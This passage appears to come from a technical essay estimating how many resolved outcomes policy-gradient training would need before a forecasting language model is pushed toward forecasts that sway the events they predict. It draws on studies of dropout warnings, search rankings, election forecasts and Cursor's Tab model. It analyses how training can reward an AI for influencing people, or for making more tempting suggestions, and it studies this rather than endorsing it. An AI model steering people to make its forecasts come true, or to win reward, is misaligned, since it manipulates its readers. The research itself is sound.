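Suppose that instead of receiving a separate score for each forecast, the model answers 100 unrelated questions in one session and receives a single reward, the sum of its 100 scores. Training then credits or blames each forecast for the luck of the other 99. For 100 questions like the one in the running example, the luck in the total has a standard deviation of 2.4 instead of 0.24. One forecast's influence on the total is no larger than before, so the ratio of its influence to the luck falls to 0.000125. The number of resolutions needed rises from 2.56 million to 256 million, as it would if the slope were ten times smaller.

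*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) analyses the same problem in agents that act in simulated rooms. In one task, the agent can pick up a key, then spends 30 seconds collecting apples for points, and finally reaches a door that opens only if it has the key. The apple reward doesn't depend on the key, but a standard policy gradient credits the decision to pick up the key with all later reward, including the apples. The paper shows that the variance of the apple reward adds noise to the gradient but no signal.

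They also separated the effect of the unrelated reward's size from the effect of its randomness. One version of the task always had 36 apples, while in another the number varied around the same average. The agent learned more slowly in both than when apples were worth nothing, but the varying number hurt learning much more, even after the agent had learned to collect the apples. This matches the formula, since a good baseline can subtract a constant reward but not a random one.

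Averaging over S independent episodes multiplies Hung and colleagues' squared measure of signal-to-noise by S, and therefore the ratio used here by √S. They warn that enough unrelated variance can still cancel any gain from averaging. Their remedy was a memory mechanism that passes credit from the final reward back to the earlier action that made it possible. A forecasting service has an easier option because it can score each question separately.

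In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) derived a limit of this kind for language-model agents. They split the reward into a part that depends on the model's answer and random noise that doesn't. They proved that the signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient estimated from G answers is at most √G times the standard deviation of the reward divided by that of the noise.

As printed, this bound is too loose for weak effects. The standard deviation in its numerator includes the noise, so the bound can never fall below √G. The proof also works if the numerator uses only the standard deviation of the part that depends on the answer. For influence, that standard deviation is ε|2p − 1|s, or 0.0003 in the running example, and the standard deviation of the noise is 0.24. The tighter bound for a single answer is therefore 0.0003/0.24 = 0.00125, which equals the ratio derived above.

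The bound extends the result beyond bell curves, which matters because language models produce a probability by writing out text, and the distribution of their answers can have any shape. The bound depends only on how much the expected reward varies between answers, so no arrangement of the model's parameters can get a clearer signal about influence from the same spread. It requires independent noise for each answer, so it applies when answers have separate outcomes but not when they share one. Pooling 100 questions into one reward multiplies the noise in the bound by ten, which agrees with the calculation above.

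Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of randomness in practice, using a 3-billion-parameter model that had to cross a simulated frozen lake without control over every slip. Success rates fell as they made the ice more random. To address weak signals, they trained only on the prompts where rewards differed most between answers. This helped when randomness was at 50 percent or below, but the benefit disappeared at 80 to 100 percent.

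That remedy would do little for a forecaster with separate outcomes. In the running example, influence accounts for about one part in 640,000 of the variance in rewards. Choosing the questions whose rewards vary most would mainly select those where luck matters most.

### Two senses of "detectable"

A statistician can use a forecasting service's records to test whether its forecasts affect events by regressing outcomes on how far each announced forecast was from the model's usual answer. In the running example, the estimated slope has a standard error of 0.08 after 10,000 resolutions, which is too large to detect a true slope of 0.01. After 2.56 million resolutions, the standard error is 0.005, so the true slope is two standard errors from zero. The same is true of the push in training, because the test and the training updates use the same information.

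Training, however, applies every update without first testing for a push toward influence. The average update contains that push, which acts on the model's weights at any size, even when it is too small to detect in the data.

How far the push determines the result of a particular run depends on the amount of data. Suppose training takes small steps of constant size, and ignore for now the pull of accuracy, which limits movement in both directions. The table gives the total contribution of the push and the typical contribution of luck, both in multiples of the step size, and the chance that the central forecast ends higher than it started.

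| Resolutions | Total push | Typical total of the noise | Chance of ending higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60 | 480 | 55% |
| 640,000 | 3,840 | 3,840 | 84% |
| 2.56 million | 15,360 | 7,680 | 98% |

After 10,000 resolutions, the push has moved the forecast up by 60 units, but luck has typically moved it up or down by 480. Luck moves the weights even without a push. Wang and colleagues give a short proof that under pure noise, the average squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of updates. A developer who found that a model's forecasts had drifted upward after 10,000 resolutions would therefore have almost no reason to blame influence.

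There is good evidence that training can succeed even when individual updates are unreliable. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained agents to control simulated bodies, including a humanoid. They compared the gradients that training normally uses, estimated from about 2,000 steps of experience, with a much better estimate from ten million steps. The two were poorly correlated, and sometimes uncorrelated or even negatively correlated, but the agents kept improving.

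Language-model training has noisy gradients too. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports a ratio of squared signal to noise of −14.7 for GRPO on a set of maths problems, measured across eight answers to the same prompt. This ratio can't be negative, so the figure is presumably on a logarithmic scale, where a value below zero means more noise than signal. The problems have definite answers, so none of this noise came from luck in the outcome.

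A ratio below one is thus normal and doesn't by itself prevent learning. But these results give only limited support to the idea that training would find a weak influence slope. In both cases the agent's behavior had a large effect on its reward, whereas a forecaster's influence barely changes its reward when the slope is 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why such poor gradients work.

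The push is easier to detect across many training runs than within one. If 256 services each trained a separate model on 10,000 independent resolutions, about 141 of the models would be expected to end higher and 115 lower, and no developer could detect the push from their own data alone. Averaged over all 256 models, and so over 2.56 million resolutions, the movement would be two standard errors from zero.

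## How large are real effects, and how many resolutions do real systems collect?

The figure of 2.56 million resolutions assumes an influence slope of 0.01. Researchers have measured how some predictions affected their outcomes, but they rarely measure a slope. Measuring one would require publishing different probabilities for comparable events and counting how often the events then happened. Most studies instead compare two labels or two positions in a list.

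The formula can still use such results, because it requires only εs, the typical change in the event's probability due to the model's own variation. Suppose a system picks one of two labels at random, and one label makes the event 5 percentage points more likely than the other. Each label then moves the probability 2.5 points from its average, so εs is 0.025. The push is two standard errors from zero after 4q(1 − q)/(εs)² resolutions, where q is the event's average probability.

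The change has to be in percentage points. Studies often report relative changes, and a large relative change in a rare event may be a tiny change in its probability.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, and schools could look up this estimate and a risk category online.

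Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, estimated the high-risk label's effect on graduation using a regression discontinuity design. The system assigned the label by applying a cut-off to a continuous score. Students just above and just below the cut-off are otherwise nearly alike, so if graduation rates jump there, the label is probably the cause. Using data on more than 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021, they estimated that the label raised on-time graduation by 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 12. The calculations below treat these figures as percentage points.

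If the effect is real, the forecast is self-defeating, because a low predicted chance of graduating leads the school to help, which makes the student more likely to graduate. About 97 percent of low-risk students graduated on time, against 70 percent of high-risk students. Most of that gap exists because the system predicts well, so comparing the raw rates could make the label seem very harmful even if it helps.

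The interval is wide for such a large dataset because only students near the cut-off provide much information about what happens there. Its width implies a standard error of about 3.6 points. If 80 percent of students graduate, a simple randomised trial with 250 students in each group would be as precise.

Randomised trials of early-warning systems test whether having a system helps a school, but they don't show what would have happened to a particular student with a different score. One trial that Perdomo and colleagues describe covered 73 schools with roughly 38,000 students, and about half of the schools adopted a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absenteeism and no detectable change in the other measured outcomes, such as suspensions. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

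The results may be weak partly because the forecasts did little to determine what schools did. In Wisconsin, the department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first but did not require it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the department also gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and kept no systematic record of how schools responded.

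### Why a cut-off has no single slope

Suppose schools look only at the risk category. Lowering a student's predicted chance of graduating from 0.90 to 0.89 then has no effect, but lowering it from just above the cut-off to just below changes the student's real chance by 5 points. The slope of the real chance with respect to the prediction is therefore zero everywhere except at the cut-off, where it is infinite.

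No student faces the slope of about −0.19 that comes from dividing the 5 points by the 27-point gap between the two groups' graduation rates. Using that slope in the formula would give misleading answers for nearly everyone.

A better approach is to estimate how often variation in the model's own forecasts would move a student across the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.80 and forecasts vary with the usual spread of 0.05, though neither number comes from Wisconsin. A student whose central forecast is 0.80 gets the label half the time, and training on such students would need about 1,600 resolutions for the push to be two standard errors from zero. A student whose central forecast is 0.90 gets the label about one time in 44, and training on such students would need nearly 90,000 resolutions.

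For all students with central forecasts between 0.75 and 0.85, the requirement is about 2,200, close to a thousandth of the figure in the running example. But this assumes a true effect of 5 points. An effect of 1 point, which is well inside the confidence interval, would require 25 times as many students, and an effect of zero would produce no push.

A forecast above 0.5 scores better when the student graduates, and the high-risk label makes graduation more likely. Training would therefore push borderline students' forecasts in an unusual direction, down into the range that gets them help. More of these students would graduate, but their forecasts would understate their chances.

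### The order of search results

The strongest experimental evidence concerns rankings. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results during people's normal internet use. More than 80 participants made about 57,000 searches over five months. On Google, moving the first result down one place reduced its clicks by 42 percent, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When advertisements or shopping boxes also appeared above the results, the reduction was 66 percent. The effect was larger on Bing, but the estimate is less certain because participants made few of their searches there.

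The arrangement for each search was chosen at random, so the differences can't be due to better results usually appearing first. But the experiment involves few people, and one person's searches are not fully independent, so the 57,000 searches provide less information than single searches by 57,000 people would.

If people click on the first result in 40 percent of searches, moving it down one place would lower its chance of a click by 42 percent of that, or about 17 percentage points. According to the formula, a search engine that used the two orders equally often would need only about 120 searches for this difference to be two standard errors from zero.

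Advertisements show how much the starting rate matters. *Performative Power* (2022) discusses a study by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who found that an advertisement received 0.0048 more clicks per display in the top position than in the second. The second position averaged 0.02326 clicks per display, so the relative increase is 21 percent, half the 42 percent drop for search results. But the absolute increase is less than half a percentage point, so the formula gives about 17,000 displays, roughly 140 times as many as for the search results.

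Neither result gives an influence slope. A search engine might predict each result's chance of a click and sort the results by that number. Raising one prediction from 0.30 to 0.31 would then have no effect unless another result's prediction was in between. If one was, the two results would swap places, and the first would gain clicks, partly by taking them from the other. So the effect of a small change depends on the predictions for competing results. Users also respond only to the order, because they never see the predicted numbers. These experiments show that a system's output can have a large effect on the behavior it predicts, but they provide little evidence about how people respond to being told "80 percent" instead of "85 percent".

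### Election forecasts and turnout

Election forecasts do state a probability that people read. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) report experiments in which these forecasts made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and lowered turnout. A co-author's online summary, also titled *Projecting confidence*, describes a survey experiment with a national sample and a hypothetical race. Participants were substantially more certain of the winner when they saw a probability than when they saw the equivalent vote share with its margin of error. The Pew Research Center, where Messing worked at the time, says only that the forecasts may lower turnout.

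A forecast that lowers turnout doesn't change the result if supporters of both candidates stay at home in equal proportion. It is self-defeating if mostly the leader's supporters stay at home, and self-fulfilling if mostly the trailing candidate's supporters do. To estimate the influence slope, one has to know which voters respond and how close the race is.

The numbers in this example are assumed. Suppose that when the published forecast rises from 0.80 to 0.85, turnout among the leader's supporters falls from 60 to 59.9 percent and the other side's turnout stays the same. The leader's share of the vote then falls by about 0.04 percentage points. If the final share has a standard deviation of 2 points, the leader's chance of winning falls by about 0.6 points. Dividing this change of −0.006 by the 0.05 rise in the forecast gives an influence slope of about −0.12.

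This slope is 12 times as large as in the running example, even though the assumed change in turnout is tiny. An experiment would need nearly 2 million voters in each group to detect a 0.1-point difference in turnout, so a null result from an ordinary experiment would not mean that the slope is negligible.

However, there are far too few elections for training to detect this effect. With a slope of −0.12, the formula gives about 18,000 as the number of resolutions needed. American voters choose about 470 members of Congress every two years. Most of those races are much safer than the one in the example, but even if all of them were as uncertain, collecting that many outcomes would take more than 75 years.

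Medical examples show the direction of a forecast's effect more clearly than its size. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts two kinds of hospital forecast. A high predicted risk of readmission can trigger follow-up care that prevents it. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes death more likely. One hospital could use both, so no single slope fits all hospital forecasts.

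### How many outcomes forecasting runs have used

Recent training runs for forecasting models use thousands of questions, nearly all of which had resolved before training began. For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used 5,120 questions with prediction dates between July 2024 and January 2025, and they note that they did not evaluate feedback loops from deployment. For *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Their model searched the web for evidence, while several filters blocked anything published after the forecast date. In both cases the events were already over, so the influence slope was exactly zero.

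There are more scored answers than questions. Afifi and colleagues trained for 33 steps, each with 64 questions and eight answers per question, or about 16,900 answers in total. But the eight answers to a question are scored against the same outcome, so luck in that outcome affects all eight scores. Sampling more answers, or repeating the same questions, gives the model more practice but no new outcomes.

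The same applies to forecasts of one event on several dates. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,028 past Polymarket events into 3,965 forecasting tasks by asking about each event at different times before it resolved. This improved the model's forecasts because the model learned to handle different amounts of evidence, but there are still only 1,028 independent outcomes for measuring influence.

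*FutureWorld* is the exception because it used live questions. Each model trained on roughly 2,600 resolved questions in eight days. But *FutureWorld*'s slope is probably close to zero, and its training method lacks the influence term in any case.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes the largest run in this group. According to Afifi and colleagues, it trained on 10,000 resolved questions plus 100,000 synthetic ones.

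Suppose all of these questions had been live and a service had published each forecast separately. With the event probability and spread from the running example, the push is two standard errors from zero when the slope is 16/√N, where N is the number of outcomes.

| Run | Independent outcomes | Events | Slope that would be needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ALPHABET* | 1,028 | Past | 0.50 |
| *Do Your Own Research* | 2,113 | Past | 0.35 |
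| *FutureWorld* | About 2,600 | Live | 0.31 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | Past | 0.22 |
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* | 110,000, mostly synthetic | Past | 0.05 |

Slopes of 0.2 to 0.5 would mean that readers respond very strongly to forecasts. The hypothetical bank has a slope of 0.4 at a forecast of 10 percent, so a run of this size could detect influence that strong. It could not detect a slope of 0.01, because even with 110,000 outcomes the resulting push would be only 0.4 standard errors from zero.

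At *FutureWorld*'s rate of about 320 usable outcomes a day, a live service would need nearly 22 years to collect 2.56 million. The system generates about 2,050 suitable questions a day before reducing them to 500. If it used them all, and the same share resolved on time, collection would take a little over five years. The true time would probably be longer, because the reduction to 500 is partly meant to remove similar questions. Two questions about neighbouring temperature ranges in the same city on the same day have closely related outcomes, so together they provide less information than two independent questions.

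### A system with enough data

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, collects outcomes much faster than this. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it to the programmer, who can press Tab to accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it by policy gradient on users' reactions, and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update.

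Many requests don't lead to a visible suggestion, and Jain does not say how many do. Even if only one request in 156 produced an independent outcome, a day of requests would produce 2.56 million outcomes. If one in ten did, the requests between two updates would produce that many.

But Cursor's reward is not a proper scoring rule. In the simplified version that Jain describes, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero if it shows nothing. Showing a suggestion therefore earns a positive reward on average only if the user has more than a 25 percent chance of accepting it. The model never outputs an estimate of that chance, and being wrong about it doesn't lower its reward as long as it still makes the right choice about whether to show the suggestion.

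A forecaster under the Brier score gains from influence only because the event becomes more predictable, and it loses accuracy if its forecast strays too far from the truth. Training rewards the Tab model directly for getting the user to accept its suggestions. If two suggestions are equally good guesses at what the programmer was about to type, training favours the more tempting one.

Cursor reports that the new model makes 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accept them at a 28 percent higher rate. Both changes could come from making no suggestion when acceptance is unlikely, so they are not evidence that the model has learned to influence programmers. The system collects many resolutions because each prediction concerns a minor action by one person and resolves within moments.

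A probability forecaster could have some of the same advantages. An app might tell each user every morning how likely they are to complete that day's exercise goal, and record the outcome by midnight. Each forecast is about the person reading it, who can act on it, and each user has a separate outcome. With a million users, the app would collect a million resolutions a day.

### Data needed and data available

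The table compares these settings. Unless otherwise noted, each row assumes an event probability of 0.8 and a spread of 0.05. All rows except the first two also assume that training rewards each published forecast according to its own outcome, since ordinary supervised retraining would produce no push.

| Setting | Effect of the forecast | Resolutions needed | Resolutions available | Could training show the push? |
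|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on past events | Slope exactly 0 | No number is enough | 1,028 to 110,000 | No |
| *FutureWorld* as it ran | Slope near 0 (assumed) | No number is enough, since answers share an outcome | About 2,600 | No |
| Published forecasts on news questions | Slope 0.001 (assumed) | 256 million | At most 480,000 a year | No |
| The same, with a stronger effect | Slope 0.01 (assumed) | 2.56 million | At most 480,000 a year | After five years or more |
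| Forecasts for Congress | Slope −0.12 (assumed turnout effect) | 18,000 | About 470 every two years | No |
| Students near a dropout cut-off | 5-point jump (measured, but may be zero) | 2,200 | 3,250 a year (assumes 5 percent of students are near it) | Yes, if the effect is real |
| First and second search results | 17-point jump (measured drop, assumed click rate) | 120 | 57,000 in one experiment | Yes, but a ranking is not a stated probability |
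| Daily forecasts in a personal app | Slope 0.01 (assumed) | 2.56 million | 1 million a day (assumed) | Yes, within three days |

The push toward influence could not be detected in current forecasting runs, even if they were several times larger. Their questions are mostly about public events. In Afifi and colleagues' training set, for example, 40 percent concern politics and 34 percent concern finance or cryptocurrency. Public events that resolve in large numbers, such as daily temperatures, mostly don't depend on anyone's forecast. Events that people could plausibly change after reading a forecast, such as elections, are much rarer.

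Forecasts about individuals can combine a real effect with many outcomes. The school system comes close, since Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade. But the system makes its forecasts at the start of grades 5 to 8, so the results arrive five to eight school years later. If the label's effect were 1 point instead of 5, the state would need about 17 years' worth of students.

The personal app is the only probability forecaster in the table that could show the push quickly, but both its slope and its number of users are assumptions. With a slope of 0.001, showing the push would take about 256 days instead of three.

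## What changes when many similar questions share features?

The three-day figure for the exercise app was based on a million forecasts a day all pushing the same number in the same direction. But users differ. Someone who exercises most mornings may get a forecast of 0.8, and someone who rarely does may get 0.2. If the influence slope is positive, training pushes the 0.8 up and the 0.2 down.

A language model uses the same parameters for every forecast, so an update prompted by one user's result also changes the forecasts for other users. Small updates in the same direction can therefore add up over many resolutions, but updates in opposite directions can cancel.

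### How a shared parameter collects pushes

In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) proposed that neural networks learn general patterns because similar examples have similar gradients, which reinforce each other when training averages them. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) illustrated this with a very small model trained on four examples. Each example has one feature of its own and one that all four share. In the average gradient, the component for the shared feature is four times as large as that for any individual feature, so the shared feature's weight changes four times as fast. Without the shared feature, the model can still memorise the four examples, but what it learns doesn't help with new ones.

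That example involves no luck. In forecasting, a shared parameter collects the luck of every outcome along with the pushes. Let f be how far a forecast moves when the shared parameter rises by one unit. One resolution then gives the parameter an average push of f × ε(2p − 1), and N resolutions give it

N × the average of f·ε·(2p − 1).

The noise still grows only as √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio also grows as √N, provided the average push isn't zero. If each forecast had its own parameter, each parameter would get one resolution, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/800, however many forecasts the service made. The earlier figure of 2.56 million resolutions assumed full sharing, with f equal to 1 throughout.

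### When the pushes cancel

Suppose half of the app's forecasts are 0.8 and half are 0.2, all with a slope of 0.01. One shared parameter raises every forecast. Another makes every forecast more extreme, for example by multiplying its log-odds, which moves 0.8 up and 0.2 down by the same amount.

| What the parameter does | Push from a forecast of 0.8 | Push from a forecast of 0.2 | Average push |
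|---|---|---|---|
| Raises every forecast | +0.006 | −0.006 | 0 |
| Makes every forecast more extreme | +0.006 | +0.006 | +0.006 |

The noise from one resolution is 4.8 for either parameter. After 2.56 million resolutions, the push toward extreme forecasts is two standard errors from zero, while the parameter that raises every forecast has changed only by chance. So if this app's training did reward influence, its forecasts would become more extreme but would not rise overall.

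The cancellation is complete only because the two groups are equal in size. If 70 percent of the forecasts were 0.8 and 30 percent were 0.2, the parameter that raises every forecast would get an average push of 0.0024, and it would take 16 million resolutions for that push to stand out equally well.

The direction also depends on how people respond. One user who reads "85 percent" may feel encouraged, while another may decide there is no need to try so hard. Suppose the forecasts are self-fulfilling for 60 percent of users, with a slope of +0.01, and self-defeating for the other 40 percent, with a slope of −0.01. The average slope is then 0.002, a fifth of the original. Because the required data grow with the inverse square of the slope, the app needs 25 times as many resolutions.

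| Share self-fulfilling | Average slope | Resolutions needed | Time for the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 2.56 million | 3 days |
| 80% | 0.006 | 7.1 million | 7 days |
| 60% | 0.002 | 64 million | 64 days |
| 55% | 0.001 | 256 million | 256 days |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough | Never |

These figures apply to a model that can't distinguish the two groups. If it can, different parameters may respond to each group, and the pushes may not cancel.

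Pushes from similar questions don't always agree. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that an update direction can suit some prompts and fit others poorly. Its experiments include a 7-billion-parameter model trained by GRPO on three sets of maths problems, all of which have the same goal, a correct answer. Pushes are probably less likely to agree when they come from forecasts that affect people in opposite ways.

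More data can't make up for forecasts that push in different directions. With an even split between self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts, the average push is zero, and more resolutions only show this more precisely. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) makes a similar point about critics, extra networks that estimate future reward to reduce noise. An inaccurate critic can turn the average update away from the true gradient, and larger batches don't correct the error.

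Shared parameters are also pushed by parts of training unrelated to influence. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, or a bonus for varied answers. When Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by how much their rewards varied, the gradient from these additions was about equally strong in all six, while the gradient from the task shrank as the rewards varied less. Even a light penalty can match the push from influence. If forecasts follow a bell curve with a spread of 0.05, a standard penalty with a weight of 0.001 produces a push of 0.006 once the central forecast is 0.015 away from where it started. This push doesn't depend on outcomes, so their randomness adds no noise to it.

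### Three meanings of "10,000 forecasts"

A service might give 10,000 readers a forecast in three quite different ways:

- **Separate events:** each reader gets a forecast about a different event, such as their own exercise goal.
- **Separate answers:** all the readers ask a chat assistant about the same event, such as the failure of a bank, and the model samples a new answer for each of them.
- **One announcement:** the model samples one answer about the bank, and a newspaper prints it for everyone.

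Suppose each reader's response gives the forecast they see an influence slope of 0.00001 on the event it concerns.

When a newspaper prints 0.85 instead of 0.80, all 10,000 readers respond to the same change. Their slopes add up to 0.1, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.0125 per event. The push is two standard errors from zero after 25,600 such events.

The chat assistant gives some readers an answer of 0.84 and others 0.77. These differences mostly cancel, so the average answer varies with a standard deviation of 0.0005, a hundredth of the usual spread. This variation typically changes the chance of a bank failure by 0.00005, compared with 0.005 for the newspaper. By the simple formula, the ratio is 0.000125, and the assistant needs 256 million events.

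For K readers who each contribute a slope of ε, the ratios are

one announcement: Kεs/√(q(1 − q))

separate answers: √K·εs/√(q(1 − q)).

The table applies the simple formula to each group of 10,000 readers.

| What the readers get | Total push | Noise | Ratio | Groups of 10,000 readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One announcement | 0.06 | 4.8 | 0.0125 | 25,600 |
| Separate answers, one event | 0.06 | 480 | 0.000125 | 256 million |
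| Separate events | 0.06 | 480 | 0.000125 | 256 million |

Raising the model's central forecast from 0.80 to 0.85 raises the bank's chance of failure by 0.005 in both the assistant and newspaper cases. But the newspaper's training needs only a ten-thousandth as many events to show the effect, because variation in its forecasts reveals the readers' combined response.

For the assistant, 256 million events is too low because the simple formula leaves out noise from the ordinary accuracy correction, 2(y − p). This noise is small for a single forecast, but all 10,000 answers share one outcome, so the correction moves the forecast in the same direction for every answer. The combined noise has a standard deviation of 8,000, far more than the 480 in the table. An analyst looking for influence could subtract the correction, but training applies it, so the assistant would need about 71 billion events.

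These calculations also assume that training compares each reward with a benchmark from other events. If it compares the 10,000 answers with one another, as group-relative training does, the influence term cancels. Rewarding each answer with the total score of all 10,000 doesn't make the push larger relative to the luck, because it multiplies both by 10,000.

Research on maths problems can be misleading here, because a maths problem has a fixed solution, so additional answers don't share a random outcome. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in experiments with GRPO, the total number of answers mattered more than how they were divided among problems. Updates based on 128 problems with 8 answers each worked about as well as those based on 64 problems with 16 answers each.

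Even in maths, answers to the same problem partly repeat each other. *BPPO* (2026) compared the gradients of answers to grade-school problems, with 16 answers per problem. Gradients were much more similar between two correct answers to the same problem, or two incorrect ones, than between answers to different problems.

### When outcomes are correlated

The same chance event can affect many separate outcomes. On a rainy day, for example, many of the app's users miss their exercise goals. A million forecasts on such a day may provide much less information about influence than a million unrelated ones, depending on how the forecasts vary.

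The main noise in an update is the luck in the outcome multiplied by the forecast's deviation from the model's usual answer. Suppose it rains and two users miss their goals. If the app announced 0.85 to the first, above its usual answer, and 0.75 to the second, below it, the bad luck pushes the usual answer down for the first user and up for the second. When the deviations are independent, these effects are as likely to oppose as to reinforce each other, so correlation between outcomes doesn't increase the total of this noise.

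If all the forecasts deviate together, the shared luck no longer cancels. This could happen if the app used a new version of its model each day, some versions gave slightly higher forecasts to everyone, and training learned only from comparisons between days. For N forecasts whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ with one another, the effective number of independent resolutions is then

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

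With a million forecasts a day and a correlation ρ of 0.001, the effective number of independent forecasts per day is 999. The app would need seven years of data instead of three days. More users would hardly help, because the effective number for one day cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1,000 here.

Economists use the same formula to correct for people in the same state or industry having related outcomes. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a version that covers both of the app's cases. Correlation multiplies the variance of an estimate by about

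1 + ρₓρᵤ(N − 1),

where ρᵤ is the correlation between outcomes, after allowing for known causes, and ρₓ is the correlation between values of the factor under study. For the app, that factor is the forecast's deviation. Independent deviations make ρₓ zero, so the variance doesn't increase. A common deviation makes it 1, which gives the effective number above.

Cameron and Miller illustrate the danger with Moulton's study of earnings, which examined factors that were the same for everyone in a state. The study covered 18,946 people in 49 states, or about 387 per state. The correlation within states was only 0.032, but it multiplied the variance of the estimated effects by 13.3, so 387 people provided about as much information about those effects as 29 independent ones. Ilyas and colleagues mention a related problem in training simulated robots, where a batch usually contains far fewer independent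 attempts than recorded steps.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the need for this adjustment depends on whether researchers sampled whole groups or assigned the treatment to whole groups. Correlated outcomes alone don't justify it. In their simulation, 10 million people belong to 100 groups of equal size, and a coin toss decides whether each person gets a treatment. The treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowers it by 1 in the other half. In repeated samples of 1 percent of the population, ordinary standard errors were accurate, while the adjusted ones were much too large.

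Self-fulfilling and self-defeating events have the same structure as these groups. If a service covers every type of event, the opposite slopes cancel. But suppose its training data cover only ten types, chosen at random from a large pool in which half have a slope of +0.01 and half have a slope of −0.01. The average slope in the data will then typically be about 0.003 in one direction or the other, so training would push toward influence even though the average across all types is zero. If the mix of types changed the next year, the push could reverse.

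Independent deviations keep shared luck from adding up in the main source of noise, but not in the accuracy correction, which doesn't depend on the deviation. After a rainy day, training lowers forecasts for everyone, including users who were just unlucky. In the running example, this effect becomes as large as the main noise when the number of forecasts times the correlation between outcomes reaches about 36. With a correlation of 0.001, that takes only 36,000 forecasts.

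### How much do gradients agree in practice?

Chatterjee and Zielinski measure agreement as the average number of examples, including its own, that one example's gradient helps. This number is 1 if the gradients have nothing in common. In their four-example model it is 2.5, because each example's gradient helps its own example fully and the other three half as much.

They also trained a standard image-recognition network and measured agreement across 50,000 photographs. An image helped about 1 image at the start, 40 at the peak, 20 during most of the learning and 1 at the end. So even in a task that networks learn well, an image helps only a tiny fraction of the others.

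Language models show a similar pattern. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compared gradients for different prompts in the lowest block of Gemma-4, an open model from Google. It measured the cosine of the angle between gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average cosine was 0.018 for text prompts and 0.003 for images.

These values are close to zero, but the part the gradients share can still build up when they are added. If N gradients have equal length and an average cosine of c, the shared part of their sum becomes as large as the rest when N is about 1/c. For the text prompts, that takes only about 56 gradients.

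The corresponding value for the influence push in the running example is the square of 1/800, or about 0.0000016, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the figure for text prompts. At that value, the common part takes 640,000 resolutions to match the rest. By Chatterjee and Zielinski's measure, where 1 means no agreement, a sample of 50,000 forecasts would average about 1.08. Chance variation would easily hide such a difference.

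Still, consistent gradients can build up even when much of the data is random. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) randomly corrupted part of the text given to a small, untrained language model. With larger batches, the combined gradient from the clean text grew relative to that from the corrupted text. However, the clean text had plenty of patterns to learn, whereas a slope of 0.01 leaves only a very faint pattern in the outcomes.

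How much a larger batch helps depends on how well the examples' gradients agree. *GRZO* (2026) derives the two extremes for a method that trains language models without computing gradients directly. A batch of B examples cuts the number of steps by a factor of up to B when the gradients agree perfectly, but gives no such speed-up when they are at right angles.

### The gradient noise scale

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) introduced a more widely used measure, the *gradient noise scale*. In its simple form, it is the total variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. When the gradient is averaged over that number of independent examples, its signal and noise are equally large.

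For the influence push alone, the noise scale is 4.8²/0.006², or 640,000 resolutions, a quarter of the 2.56 million needed for two standard errors.

A service doesn't have to collect 640,000 resolutions before each update, because noise also averages out over many small updates, as McCandlish and colleagues note. They estimated the largest useful batch size for a range of tasks and found values from 20, for a small image model, to over 10 million, for agents playing the video game Dota 2. A noise scale of 640,000 is therefore not too large for training in general. But a game simulator can produce as many examples as the developer's computing budget allows, while a forecasting service has to wait for events to happen.

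Later measurements confirm that language-model training is noisy. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the noise scale in 433 training runs, including runs of language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters. For language models, it reached about a million tokens, the word fragments that such models process. Models of different sizes had similar noise scales once they predicted text equally well, so having more parameters did not in itself make gradients clearer. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a much larger effect, and raising it 8- or 16-fold changed the noise scale by nearly a factor of ten.

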